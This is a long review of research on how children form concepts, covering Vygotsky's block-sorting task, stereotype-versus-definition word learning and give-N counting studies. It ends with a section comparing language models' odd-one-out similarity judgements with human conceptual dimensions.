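| Age group | Blocks score, % of maximum | Lowest and highest individual score, out of 36 | Transfer score, % of maximum | Glasses and candles alone, group points out of 80 |
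|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 5–7 | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 32% | 6–19 | 9% | 8 |
| 8 | 47% | 10–26 | 58% | 50 |
| 11 | 63% | 15–30 | 68% | 45 |
| 15 | 89% | 24–36 | 90% | 70 |
| Adults | 96% | 30–36 | 88% | 60 |

The three-year-olds scored 16% of the maximum, barely above the lowest possible score of 14%. They ignored the names and built towers, rainbows and families of blocks. Among the other groups, scores rose steadily with age. Towsey and Macdonald emphasize the rise of 25 percentage points between ages 11 and 15, when Vygotsky thought true conceptual thinking begins, and say that it verified his claim.

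These percentages reflect how well people of different ages handled the whole task, not just the correction test, which contributes at most three of the 36 points. A child could also lose points for needing a hint, describing the groups badly or forgetting that there were four of them. The individual sessions show much more clearly what happened when a wrong name came up.

### Two layouts that looked solved

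One five-year-old boy said that two round "mur" blocks belonged with the "cevs" because they were circles. By then the names of five "cevs" were visible, and only one was round. The "lag" and "bik" groups also contained circles with their names showing. The boy kept to his answer, adding that the "cev" group also had a blue block and a white block.

Soon all his blocks were in the right groups. But every name was now face up, so a child could have produced this layout by matching the words, without noticing height or width. Towsey and Macdonald asked him what the blocks in each group had in common. With some prompting, he said that two of them were the same colour and the others were different colours. When they pointed to blocks that didn't fit, he began to talk about shape instead. Hanfmann and Kasanin call this kind of result a *pseudo-solution*.

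Other players also learned little from seeing the names. According to the fuller account in Towsey's *Presentation and Discussion of the Findings* (2007), 20 people went on until all 21 remaining blocks were face up, and 16 of them still hadn't discovered that the names depended on height and width. The 16 were all ten of the three-year-olds, plus three five-year-olds, two eight-year-olds and one 11-year-old.

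An eight-year-old girl came much closer. She had also arranged the blocks correctly, and her descriptions referred to size. She called the "lags" big and said the "biks" were almost the same size as each other and had the same name. The "murs" were "all the same size", and so were the "cevs". All of this was true, but it didn't explain how a "mur" differs from a "cev". When the experimenters asked her to sort the blocks again, she mixed blocks of different sizes and seemed untroubled by the inconsistencies. Towsey and Macdonald concluded that she had not formed a stable combination of height and width.

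Her second attempt is stronger evidence than her descriptions. English has no single word for "tall and narrow", and an eight-year-old might well say "the same size" when she means that two blocks match in both dimensions. Vygotsky found that adolescents could use a concept correctly and explain it badly. Sorting the blocks again requires no explanation, and a child who had worked out the rule should have been able to reproduce the groups. She could have been tired or bored by then, but a third attempt on another day, with the names hidden, would have helped rule this out.

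The five-year-old's case is more convincing because several pieces of evidence agree. He had already kept to his circles despite the names in front of him, and his later explanation changed as soon as someone questioned it. Even so, neither child quite had a pseudoconcept in Vygotsky's original sense. The boy could have got his groups from the labels. The girl had noticed that size mattered and perhaps learned half of the rule. An experimenter who saw only the finished layout would have judged both children fully correct.

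### Glasses and candles

In a *transfer test*, people apply a concept to new material that lacks the features of the old. Hanfmann and Kasanin did not include one, although Vygotsky had insisted that people go on to use the new words for other things. Towsey and Macdonald therefore gave players four glasses and then four candles and asked which was the "cev", the "bik", the "mur" and the "lag". A child who thought that "mur" meant triangle could not have used that meaning to choose a glass, because none of the glasses was triangular.

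The eight-year-olds scored 58% and the 11-year-olds 68%. Towsey and Macdonald warn that adults could mistake these results for evidence of true conceptual competence. To solve the blocks, a child has to ignore colour and shape. The glasses and candles did not differ in colour or shape, so size was almost the only thing left to notice. A child who remembers what the "murs" looked like can pick the tall, thin glass because it looks similar, without having worked out that the name depends on height and width together.

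The exercise had no dissociating items, because the look of a tall, thin block and the rule for "mur" both lead a child to the same glass. A harder version could use glasses in several colours and shapes, so that a child still tempted by colour would make mistakes.

The warning is reasonable, but Towsey and Macdonald apply it unevenly. They call it significant that the 15-year-olds had the best transfer scores, although that group named the same glasses and candles as the younger children and could have done so in the same way. Counting success as conceptual thinking in an adolescent but as a resemblance to it in an eight-year-old requires other evidence, such as how each of them sorted the blocks.

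The transfer totals also combine two skills. Half of the 160 points available to each group were for describing what the blocks had in common, which involves no new material. On the glasses and candles alone, the eight-year-olds did slightly better than the 11-year-olds, with 50 points out of 80 against 45, and the 15-year-olds did better than the adults, with 70 against 60. The 11-year-olds' higher total than the eight-year-olds' therefore came entirely from better descriptions. The three-year-olds' zero probably means very little, because Towsey's instructions for their sessions end with the blocks and do not mention glasses or candles.

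### How well the scores support Vygotsky

The rise between 11 and 15 is large partly because it covers four years, while the steps from five to eight and from eight to 11 cover three years each. The average gain was 5.0 percentage points a year between five and eight, 5.5 between eight and 11, and 6.3 between 11 and 15. Progress was a little faster in the last period, but these figures hardly show a sudden change. Nobody aged 12, 13 or 14 took part, so the study cannot show whether the scores jumped at some point or kept rising gradually.

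The wording of the task also changed at age 14. The experimenter told younger children the story about foreign toys and said that each name meant something in the foreign children's language. The experimenter told adolescents and adults that the task was about how people solve problems. It is hard to know which introduction helped more. The children got a useful hint that the names had meanings, but the older players may have been readier to look for a system because the experimenter had called the task a problem.

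With ten people in each group, one or two unusual children can also shift an average noticeably. *Presentation and Discussion of the Findings* shows from individual scores that the groups overlapped a good deal. The best five-year-old scored 19 points, higher than seven of the ten eight-year-olds. The best 11-year-old scored 30, the same as the lowest-scoring adult and higher than two of the 15-year-olds. This boy, who had counted faces, tried 14 approaches before he found that height and width both mattered.

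The participants were also privileged. The younger ones all went to private schools in the affluent northern suburbs of Johannesburg, and the adults all worked for a financial services company in jobs that required mathematics and judging risk. Towsey and Macdonald acknowledge that less privileged people might not do as well. The adults' jobs are a particular problem because they involved daily practice at looking for patterns and checking them. None of the adults showed pseudoconceptual reasoning, although Vygotsky thought that ordinary adults often fall back on it.

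Another difficulty is that the judges already accepted the theory. Towsey's scoring notes match the scale for level of thinking to Vygotsky's stages, with chains scoring 6, diffuse complexes 7, pseudoconcepts 8, and the fully mature concept 12. A judge who expects children to think in chains may interpret a muddled explanation as a chain, and she would almost certainly have known whether she was watching a child or an adult. The order of the stages is also open to dispute. Hanfmann and Kasanin ranked collections above chains and diffuse complexes, while Vygotsky ranked collections below both, so the same session could get a different score under their ranking.

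The stage scale accounts for only a third of the points, however, and the trend remains without it. On the other eight ratings, the six groups scored 80, 93, 126, 161, 217 and 232 out of 240, where 80 is the minimum. Some of these ratings also depend on the judge's idea of what conceptual thinking looks like, but others are closer to observation, such as whether someone could sort the blocks again without mistakes. The judges' expectations probably did not produce the whole difference between five-year-olds and adults. They could more easily have affected whether an 11-year-old's groups were classed as pseudoconcepts or concepts. An independent judge could check this by reading transcripts without knowing the speakers' ages.

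The term also became broader during the study. Towsey and Macdonald found pseudoconceptual reasoning in heaps, collections, chains and every other kind of group. They counted a three-year-old who removed an orange circle from two blue ones because it was "not the same", although she had not made a group that matched an adult concept, the feature that gave the pseudoconcept its name. These cases share a disregard for inconsistency, which is much more common than the pseudoconcept in its original sense. Among the 15-year-olds, four noticed exceptions to their own groupings and were fairly content to leave them, and two more paid no attention to whether the groups formed a consistent set.

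### Whether sorting underestimates children

*L. S. Vygotsky* (Mikhailov, 2023) sets out the main arguments of a 1972 critique by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Fodor thought that Vygotsky had decided in advance what an adult concept is, and that this determined both which experiments he ran and what he concluded from them. The block names stand for combinations of visible features, but many ordinary concepts don't. Something is tableware because people use it for eating, and being used for eating is no more visible than being tableware. A child might therefore be bad at combining height with width and still have the concept of tableware.

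Fodor also argued that children have the same kinds of thinking as adults but can apply them in fewer areas. A young child can recognise faces and learn the grammar of a language, and he thought that the mathematics needed to describe either achievement was presumably far more powerful than anything the blocks require. On his view, a child who fails with the blocks cannot yet apply this thinking to deliberate puzzle-solving.

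Mikhailov agrees that theories which tie concepts to the abstraction of visible properties are out of date, but complains that Fodor gives almost no evidence for his alternative and doesn't explain what leads a child to extend her abilities to new areas. Vygotsky's defenders can also reply that a three-year-old who speaks grammatically cannot use the rules of grammar at will, or say what they are. Vygotsky was interested in when children gain this deliberate control, and a skill that works only automatically doesn't show that they have it. This reply seems a good defence of the blocks as a test of deliberate reasoning, but it is a weaker defence of the claim that preschoolers have no true concepts.

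Fodor also disputed Vygotsky's claim that a parent and a child understand each other because they apply their words to the same objects. He argued that a parent can tell a child that witches fly on broomsticks, even though there are no witches for the word to apply to. Mikhailov answers that people can think about things that don't exist, but concedes that Vygotsky's account is imprecise. Leontiev and Luria (1972) also replied to Fodor in *Some notes concerning Dr. Fodor's 'Reflections on L.S. Vygotsky's Thought and language'*. Glassman (2014), in a message to an academic mailing list titled *Chomsky, Vygotsky, and phenomenology*, connects their reply with an old puzzle about learning. If children could understand words only as adults do, it would be hard to explain how they ever become adults.

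The psychologist Eleanor Rosch's work in the 1970s raised a different doubt, about the adults Vygotsky compared children with. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, asked people to list the attributes of things in everyday categories such as fruit and furniture. The five most typical fruits had 16 attributes in common, while the five least typical had none. If adults group fruits by overlapping similarities, a child who groups things in this way may have learned what most categories are like. The correction test would also give the wrong result for such a category, since an adult who learns that one doubtful item is not a fruit has no reason to remove the apples from the group.

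However, people can judge by likeness and also know a definition. *What Some Concepts Might Not Be* (Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman, 1983) reports that adults rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, although they know that both are odd. The block names also have definitions, so Rosch's findings don't excuse a player who fails to find them. But her findings do make it harder to infer from performance on the block task that a child's everyday concepts are inferior to an adult's, because many adult concepts would fail the same standard.

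Vygotsky's collections also raise the question of what a child thinks the task is. A young child asked to group things that go together may pair a cow with milk, where an adult would pair it with a pig. Markman and Hutchinson (1984), in *Children's Sensitivity to Constraints on Word Meaning*, tested whether such children lack the category of animals or merely find the connection with milk more interesting. They showed four- and five-year-olds a picture, such as a cow, and had them choose between another member of its category and something connected with it. When the experimenter asked for another one that was the same, the children chose the category member 25% of the time. When she gave the first picture a made-up name and asked for another thing with that name, they chose it 65% of the time. In a similar experiment with two- and three-year-olds, using narrower categories such as dogs,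 the figures were 59% and 83%.

So the children could do more than their first choices had shown. A defender of Vygotsky might welcome this, since Vygotsky held that a word directs attention to the features that matter. But the result doesn't show how the children chose the pig. A pig looks more like a cow than milk does, so a child could have judged by appearance both times, and the new word could just have prompted her to look for a likeness.

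Gelman and Markman (1986), in *Categories and Induction in Young Children*, used pictures in which appearance and category conflicted. In one set, four-year-olds saw a flamingo, a bat, and a blackbird that looked much more like the bat. The experimenter told them that the flamingo feeds its baby mashed-up food and the bat feeds its baby milk, and asked what the blackbird feeds its baby. A child who went by looks would say milk. Over 20 such sets, the children followed the category 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is good evidence that four-year-olds can reason from something other than appearance, eight years before the age at which Vygotsky thought the first true concepts form.

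In the experiment with the flamingo and the blackbird, the experimenter called both "bird", so a child could have answered by matching the words. Gelman and Markman found similar results when they used different words for members of the same category, such as "puppy" and "baby dog", which counts against simple matching. But Sloutsky, Kloos and Fisher (2007), in *When Looks Are Everything*, taught four- and five-year-olds to sort invented creatures by a rule that conflicted with how the creatures looked. The children learned to sort correctly, yet they went by looks when they had to guess which creatures shared a hidden property. Gelman and Waxman replied in the same year that the invented rule gave children no reason to expect that creatures of one kind would be alike inside, as birds are. Both findings could be right. A child may use a familiar category such as "bird" to make new inferences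 while treating a category she has just learned as only a sorting rule. The blocks test only newly learned categories, which is another reason for caution in applying results about "cev" and "mur" to "bird" and "dog".

A change of wording can also raise scores without showing that a child has the ability being tested. The psychologist Jean Piaget showed children wooden beads, most of them brown and a few white, and asked whether there were more brown beads or more wooden beads. Children under about seven usually said there were more brown ones. Piaget concluded that they could not yet think of one class as part of a larger one, an ability called *class inclusion*. His critics suspected that the children had understood the odd question as a comparison between brown and white beads.

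McGarrigle, Grieve and Hughes (1978), in *Interpreting Inclusion*, laid three black toy cows and one white one on their sides and said that they were sleeping. They asked 48 children, aged about six on average, whether there were more black cows or more cows, and 12 answered correctly. They then asked whether there were more black cows or more sleeping cows. The word "sleeping" drew attention to the whole group, and 23 children answered correctly.

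But the question has only two possible answers, so guessing would produce about 24 correct answers out of 48, and the new wording produced 23. The original wording produced only 12, far below chance, which suggests that many children were consistently comparing the black cows with the white one. The new wording made this misreading less common, but that doesn't show that the children who changed their answer understood how the two classes were related. Some of them may have stopped misreading the question and started to guess.

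## Children who use "uncle" and "five" correctly until the usual cues are removed

Keil and Batterman (1984), in *A Characteristic-to-Defining Shift in the Development of Word Meaning*, tested children on everyday words that have both a fairly clear definition and a strong stereotype, such as "uncle", "island" and "robber". An uncle is a parent's brother or an aunt's husband, but most of the uncles a five-year-old knows are also grown men who visit and bring presents. A child who has learned only the stereotype will therefore still call the right people "uncle" most of the time.

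### Uncles and islands

For each word, Keil and Batterman wrote two short stories that separated the stereotype from the definition. In one story about uncles, a man of about Daddy's age loves the child and her parents and likes to bring presents, but he isn't related to either parent. In the other, one of Mommy's brothers is only two years old. After each story, the experimenter asked whether this person could be an uncle, and why. One story for "island" described a warm strip of land with palm trees and water on every side but one. The other described a snowy place full of apartment buildings, with water all the way round.

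A child who judges by the stereotype says that the family friend is an uncle and the toddler isn't, while a child who knows the definition says the reverse. The experimenters needed both stories because some young children say yes to almost anything, and a child like that would seem to know the definition if she heard only the toddler's story.

The children were in kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade, roughly five to ten years old. Keil and Batterman scored each answer together with the child's reason for it, by whether the child relied on typical features, defining features or a mixture. The reasons help because a child can get a yes-or-no question right by luck. One kindergartner said the two-year-old was too little to be an uncle, thought an uncle should be about 24 or 25, and suggested that the toddler could be a cousin.

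The youngest children relied mostly on typical features and the oldest mostly on defining ones. Before this change, a child's use of "uncle" is much like a pseudoconcept. The change came at different ages for different words. Many kindergartners already used the definition for some words, while fourth graders still judged others partly by the stereotype.

Keil pursued this in *Concepts, Kinds, and Cognitive Development* (1989) by grouping words by subject. Children's understanding of words from the same subject tended to change at about the same time, and it changed earliest for words for moral acts, such as "lie". This is probably because adults spend a lot of time telling children what counts as a lie and very little telling them what counts as an island.

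This is a serious objection to treating the change as a new kind of thinking. If children could not think with definitions until some general ability developed, a kindergartner should not be able to do it for any word. A simpler explanation is that a child goes by a word's definition once she knows enough about the subject to tell which features matter. The same is true of adults with unfamiliar subjects. Someone who has never sailed may recognise a ketch by its general look without knowing that the position of its masts makes it one. A defender of Vygotsky could answer that definitions become a child's *usual* way of thinking only later. That fits the results, but it gives up the claim that younger children cannot think with definitions at all.

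The uncle stories are also an imperfect test, because in many families children call a close friend of their parents "uncle". A child who says the friendly visitor is an uncle may be following the way adults around her talk. The story about the toddler is less ambiguous, but a child who knows that uncles are parents' brothers may still doubt that her mother could have a brother that young. Two children could both answer no, but one who said "he's Mommy's brother, but he's too small" would know more about uncles than one who mentioned only his size.

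### Asking for five

Number words leave less room for such doubts, because no family uses "five" for seven. They also come with a familiar procedure for finding the right answer, counting, and many two-year-olds can go through its motions. Sarnecka and Carey (2008), in *How counting represents number*, compare this early counting to reciting the alphabet or playing patty-cake. Real counting is different because it tells you how many things there are.

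In 1978 the psychologists Gelman and Gallistel set out three principles that a person must follow to count the objects in a set correctly. The counter gives each object exactly one number word (the one-to-one principle) and always says the words in the same order (the stable-order principle). The last word gives the number of objects in the set (the cardinal principle).

The obvious test of the cardinal principle is to have a child count some objects and then ask how many there are, but she can answer by repeating the last word she said. *Re-visiting the competence/performance debate in the acquisition of the counting principles* (Le Corre, Van de Walle and colleagues, 2006) describes children who do this even after a badly wrong count, and others who think the last word refers to the last object rather than to the whole set.

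In Karen Wynn's *give-N* task (1990, 1992), an experimenter asks a child for a certain number of objects from a bowl. A child may count five objects perfectly and still grab a handful when asked for five. According to Sarnecka, Goldman and Slusser (2015), children at this stage don't use the result of their counting even when the experimenter asks them to count and make sure, or to fix the set.

Children learn the meanings of number words in order. At first the number of objects they give has nothing to do with the word. Most English-speaking children become "one"-knowers by age two and a half or three. A "one"-knower gives one object for "one" and two or more for every other number word. Some months later she becomes a "two"-knower, then a "three"-knower and sometimes a "four"-knower. Researchers call these children *subset-knowers* because they know the exact meaning of only some of the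 words they can recite. After this stage, which often lasts more than a year, the child starts to count out the objects and seems to master "five" and the higher numbers all at once. She is then a *cardinal-principle knower*.

Sarnecka and Carey tested 73 children and found all of these levels within a narrow age range. The table also includes the children's results on a "how many" task, which not every child completed.

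| Level on give-N | Children | Youngest and oldest | Average age | Got both "how many" questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No number words, or only "one" | 4 | 2 years 11 months to 3 years 3 months | 3 years 1 month | 0 of 4 |
| "Two"-knower | 14 | 2 years 10 months to 4 years | 3 years 3 months | 6 of 10 |
| "Three"-knower | 10 | 2 years 11 months to 4 years | 3 years 5 months | 8 of 10 |
| "Four"-knower | 9 | 3 years 5 months to 3 years 10 months | 3 years 7 months | 5 of 7 |
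| Cardinal-principle knower | 36 | 2 years 11 months to 4 years 3 months | 3 years 8 months | 34 of 36 |

Children in both groups could recite the numbers. Of the 73 children, 71 counted to ten, and the other two reached eight and nine. But the groups behaved very differently on give-N, where two-thirds of the cardinal-principle knowers counted aloud at least once while making a set, compared with six of the 37 subset-knowers.

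In the "how many" task, the experimenter held up a picture that the child couldn't see, counted the five onions or seven tomatoes in it aloud, and asked how many there were. Of the 27 children who knew only "two", "three" or "four" on give-N, 19 got both questions right. Guessing is unlikely to explain this, since a child who picked a number word at random would be right at most one time in ten. Almost every child got either both questions right or both wrong, as we would expect if some had learned to answer "how many" by repeating the last word of the count and others hadn't. That rule gives the correct answer whether or not the child knows what the word means.

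### How reliable the levels are

To assign each child a level, Sarnecka and Carey asked for one plastic lemon and then three. After a correct response they asked for one more, and after a wrong one they asked for one fewer. A child got credit for a number if she had at least twice as many successes as failures with it. Giving two lemons when the experimenter had asked for four counted as a failure for "two" as well as for "four". Without this rule, a child who handed over two lemons every time would have got credit for "two".

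Early testing revealed another way to succeed by accident. A child's handful of lemons was often five, because that was about as many as fitted comfortably. A "four"-knower might also keep adding lemons until there were more than she had a word for, and stop at five. Sarnecka and Carey therefore alternated requests for five and six. Other versions of the task stop earlier. In *Early number word learning*, the researchers asked for no more than five toy cars, and classed a child as a cardinal-principle knower if she gave five correctly at least two times out of three. A child could plausibly pass that version and fail Sarnecka and Carey's.

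Marchand and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the knower-level framework*, gave 81 children aged two to five the task twice in one session. The results were consistent overall but very inconsistent at some levels, so one result is weak evidence that a particular child is a "three"-knower. This matters more for studies that use each child's exact level to predict something else about the child than for comparisons between large groups.

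It is also unclear what the levels measure. Give-N requires a child to produce a set, and *Recognition of small numbers in subset knowers* points out that researchers know less about how producing a set relates to recognising one. When Marchand and colleagues had children name the number of things on a card, the resulting levels differed from those on give-N.

### Whether give-N hides what children know

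Gelman and others who hold that even two-year-olds understand the counting principles think tests like these underestimate children. Asking "how many" straight after someone has counted is odd, and a child may take it as a request to count again. When Gelman tried it on college students with 18 blocks, all of them counted but only one repeated the last number, so nearly all of them would have failed by the usual scoring.

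This is a good objection to treating a wrong answer to "how many" as ignorance, but it doesn't explain why so many of Sarnecka and Carey's children got that question right and then failed give-N. The question also made sense in their study, because the pictures of onions were hidden and the children had only the experimenter's count to go on.

Baroody suggested another possibility to Sarnecka and Carey, that there may be two concepts involved, one harder than the other. A child could know that the last word of a count gives the size of the set without knowing that, to get five lemons, she should count them out and stop at "five". The "how many" task requires only the first concept, while give-N requires the second, so a child who passes one and fails the other might have learned a real part of the concept and not just a trick.

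Sarnecka and Carey doubted this because of an experiment by Le Corre and colleagues. A character wanted six cookies, a puppet counted out five, and the experimenter asked the child, "is that six?" The child only had to judge the result of the puppet's count, not make a set. Cardinal-principle knowers could do this, but subset-knowers could not. The subset-knowers' failure is striking because a child could easily pass without understanding anything about sets, just by noticing that the puppet's last word was "five" and not "six".

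The disagreement continued in Baroody and Lai's *The development and assessment of counting-based cardinal number concepts* (2022), which tested the psychologist Karen Fuson's idea of two separate concepts. Three- and four-year-olds did much better on its tasks for the easier concept than on give-N, and Baroody and Lai concluded that give-N may underestimate what children understand. It seems safest to treat a failure on give-N as evidence that a child can't yet use counting to make a set, and to leave open how much she knows about the counts she hears.

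Subset-knowers know something about the higher number words. Sarnecka and Gelman (2004) told children that a box held six objects, and then either shook the box or changed how many objects were in it. Children who couldn't make a set of six tended to keep the word "six" after the shaking and to switch to another word after the change. So they knew that "six" refers to a particular number before they knew which one. Give-N results alone would not have shown this. Sarnecka and Wright (2013) note that children passed two of the three tasks in the 2004 study before they mastered the cardinal principle.

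### One more object, one more word

A child who passes give-N counts out objects until she reaches the requested number word, then stops. Sarnecka and Carey wanted to know whether she understands why this works. It works because each number word stands for exactly one more than the word before it, so when someone adds one object to a set of N, the next word in the list gives the new total. Mathematicians call the rule that takes N to N + 1 the *successor function*.

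They divided this knowledge into two parts. The first is that adding objects means moving forward in the list and removing them means moving back. To test whether children knew this, the experimenter put five red bears on one plate and five purple bears on another, saying the number each time, and then moved one bear to the other plate. She told the child that one plate now had four and the other had six, and asked which had six. She stopped any child who tried to count. Children who knew up to "three" or less did no better than chance, while "four"-knowers and cardinal-principle knowers did better. Children did just as well when the plates held five and seven, where recognising four bears at a glance could not have helped them.

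The second part is knowing how far to move along the count list. The experimenter put four frogs in a box, closed it, and made sure the child remembered the number. She then added either one or two more and asked, "Now is it five, or six?" Both words come after "four", so knowing the direction doesn't help. The "four"-knowers dropped to chance on this task, and only the cardinal-principle knowers scored above it.

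Memory problems or confusion about the instructions could have caused some of these failures. To check this, the experimenter first gave each child two easy rounds that started with one frog and ended with two or three. "Two"-knowers got 79% of these right and "three"-knowers 81%, so most of them understood the game. The task with plates of bears had no such check because children could have solved an easy round just by looking. Gelman and her colleagues had objected to give-N, arguing that young children perform best when adding and subtracting. Subset-knowers failed these two tasks even though both involved adding or subtracting.

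The cardinal-principle knowers did better than chance as a group, but many of them scored only two out of four on the frogs, which is what guessing would produce on average. Even a good score doesn't show that a particular child knows the rule. On four questions with two possible answers each, a guesser has a 1 in 16 chance of getting them all right and a 5 in 16 chance of getting at least three right. So the group as a whole knew something that the subset-knowers didn't, but it could have included some children who understood the rule and others who had only learned to count out lemons. Sarnecka and Carey describe the knowledge as fragile.

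Their questions also went no higher than seven. A child might know that four and one make five because she has often heard it or seen it on her fingers, without having any rule for numbers in general. Davidson, Eng and Barner (2012) examined this possibility in *Does learning to count involve a semantic induction?*, testing 84 children who had all passed give-N. The "semantic induction" of the title is the proposal that when a child learns to count sets correctly, she realises that every number word she knows stands for one more than the last.

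Many of the 84 children didn't know which of two numbers in their counting range was larger, or that neighbouring numbers differ by one. They did better with very small numbers such as 5 than with numbers such as 25, even if they could count past 30. Children who could count higher, or who were better at estimating the size of a set, tended to know more. Davidson and colleagues concluded that children first learn these facts number by number, and that there is little evidence for a sudden insight that covers all the numbers they can count.

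Task demands may again be the explanation. To say what follows "twenty-five", a child has to start in the middle of the list, which is difficult for someone used to starting from "one". An experimenter could test this by asking which word comes after "twenty-five" with no objects involved. If a child knows the word but still can't say how many frogs there are when one joins 25 others, her memory of the list is not the problem. The objection is also weaker for the finding about larger and smaller numbers, because answering that question doesn't require the next word.

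The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Children who pass give-N tend to have some knowledge of how small numbers follow one another, as Sarnecka and Carey found, but they can't yet extend it to the rest of the list. Later experiments support this, showing that children can solve some additions with very small numbers before they become competent counters, but can't extend this to larger numbers until some time after they learn to count. Cheung, Rubenson and Barner (2017), in *To infinity and beyond*, tested 100 children aged four to seven and found that they couldn't apply the add-one rule to all the numbers they could count to until about five and a half or six, roughly two years after they learned to count out sets.

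Each new task in this research tested a part of the concept that children could lack even if they passed the previous task. A child can recite to ten without being able to answer "how many", answer "how many" without being able to give five lemons, and give five lemons without knowing what happens to 25 when someone adds one. The earlier tests were adequate for what they directly measured, but it was a mistake to assume that a child who had one part must have the others, as an adult does.

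A child who always gives five lemons for "five", and knows that this is one more than four, surely has a good grasp of *five*, whatever she thinks about 25. A critic could therefore object, with some force, that researchers keep raising the standard, and that by this method nobody under six would have the concept of five. But the child still lacks a general understanding of how counting represents number. Counting out large sets correctly may not be enough to show that understanding, since children often give two large sets the same number word when one has a single object more than the other. Cheung and colleagues also found that children learn to apply the add-one rule throughout their counting range at about the same age as they work out that every number has another one after it.

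## Sorting and odd-one-out tasks given to language models

Language models can't hand over or sort physical objects, but they can pick the odd one out of three. The task is useful with people because they can do it without defining anything, and there is usually no correct answer. Given a tomato, a carton of milk and a fire engine, a person might leave out the fire engine because it isn't food, or the milk because it isn't red. After many choices, a researcher can work out which features the person tends to use.

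In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave each of two models about 4.7 million of these questions. The questions covered 1,854 everyday objects, and 12,340 people had already answered them online by looking at photographs. Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which accepts images, received photographs too. GPT-3.5 accepted only text, so it received each object's name and a short description.

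### From choices to dimensions

The 1,854 objects can form about 1.06 billion different threesomes, so even 4.7 million questions cover only 0.44% of them. To predict the rest, Du and colleagues used a method from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019). The method gives each object a weight of zero or more on each of several dimensions. To find how similar two objects are, you multiply their weights on each dimension and add up the products. If s(A,B) is the similarity of A and B, then:

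P(C is the odd one out) = e^s(A,B) / (e^s(A,B) + e^s(A,C) + e^s(B,C))

The 2019 paper gives the example of tomato and milk, which people might put together if the third object is a table but perhaps not if it is wine. Some invented weights show how the formula handles this:

| | Food | Drink | Furniture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Milk | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wine | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Table | 0 | 0 | 2 |

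Tomato and milk have a similarity of 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2, and each has a similarity of 0 to the table. The probability that the table is the odd one out is therefore e² / (e² + 1 + 1) = 0.79. If wine replaces the table, milk and wine have a similarity of 3, while tomato has a similarity of 2 to each of them. The tomato is now the most likely odd one out, with a probability of e³ / (e³ + e² + e²) = 0.58.

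A computer finds the dimensions and weights by starting with random weights on 100 dimensions and adjusting them until they predict the recorded choices well. A penalty on large weights pushes most of them towards zero, so each object ends up with large weights on only a few dimensions. The researchers then look at the objects with the highest weights on a dimension and give it a name, such as "animal-related". Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model because earlier research had found 66 for people.

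### How closely the dimensions match

| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices that the 66 dimensions predict (guessing: 33.3%) | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Best possible prediction | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects assigned to the right one of 18 categories (guessing: about 10%) | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions that correlate above 0.4 with a human dimension | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | |

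The first two rows measure how regular each group's own choices are, not how well the models agree with people. According to *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), researchers collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 questions, and people disagreed so often that no method could predict more than about 67% of their choices.

For the third row, Du and colleagues averaged the weights of the objects in each category, such as vehicles or tools, and checked whether a left-out object was closest to the average of its own category. It usually was, although none of the questions were about categories.

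The last row compares models and people directly. Both models had dimensions for animals, food and technology that resembled the human ones. The models lacked the human dimensions for white, red, black and tubular things, but had narrower dimensions for livestock, headwear and frozen treats. Du and colleagues concluded that the models' representations are not identical to human ones but share "fundamental similarities" with them.

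This conclusion is reasonable, but the standard for a match was fairly low. A correlation of 0.4 means one set of weights accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other. With 1,854 objects, a correlation this size is very unlikely to be luck, but the two sets could still differ greatly. The researchers also named the dimensions themselves. If the top objects on a dimension are all animals, "animal-related" is a natural name for it, but something else that most animals have in common could have produced the same list. Pseudoconcepts, such as the one behind the pile of triangles, raise the same problem.

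The descriptions given to GPT-3.5 may also have supplied the categories. They came from WordNet (a dictionary-like database), Google and Wikipedia, and definitions often state what kind of thing an object is. If a hammer and a saw are both described as tools, a model can pair them by matching that word. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions emphasise abstract categories, and report that GPT-3.5's answers matched people's more closely when it got descriptions of the particular photographs.

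GPT-3.5 had no dimension for red, perhaps also because it was given descriptions, and a definition of a fire engine need not mention its colour. Gemini had no dimensions for red or black even though it saw the photographs. *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) helps separate the effect of words from the effect of being a model. When people judged similarity from words alone, their ratings correlated at 0.73 with a model of human judgments of pictures. GPT-4o saw pictures, but its correlations were only 0.55 and 0.61 on two sets of objects. Xu, Peng and colleagues, in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared representations of about 4,442 words and found a similar gap in features related to the senses and movement.

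A model can agree with people on many triplets without using colour, because colour rarely decides the answer. Only triplets where colour does decide it can distinguish a model that uses colour from one that doesn't. In one example from Du and colleagues, people apparently chose based on a dimension for red, while the model relied on a dimension for protective things.

Du and colleagues also compared the dimensions with brain scans of people looking at photographs of everyday scenes. Gemini's dimensions fitted activity in regions that respond to faces, bodies and places nearly as well as the human dimensions did. There were no odd-one-out answers for those scenes, so the researchers used features from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, to estimate where each scene fell on the human, GPT-3.5 and Gemini dimensions. Some of the similarity between the results could come from CLIP,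 which weakens this evidence.

If the dimensions reflect stable concepts, other tasks should reveal them too. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared odd-one-out choices with lists of features and ratings of pairs. The similarities recovered from a language model's choices accounted for 80% of the variance in those recovered from people's choices. However, the paper concluded that different tasks reveal a coherent structure in people but not in the models. For example, most methods clearly separated living from nonliving things, but the pair ratings from one model, Flan-XXL, did not. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the finding may not apply to current ones. Comparing tasks is still valuable because it can expose a model that gives human-like answers in only one format.

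### When categories match but typicality doesn't

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, examined how models represent words internally instead of asking them questions. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers called an *embedding*, and words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings. The researchers took embeddings from more than 40 models for 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds, fruit and furniture. In three studies from the 1970s, two by Rosch, people had rated how typical each item was of its category.

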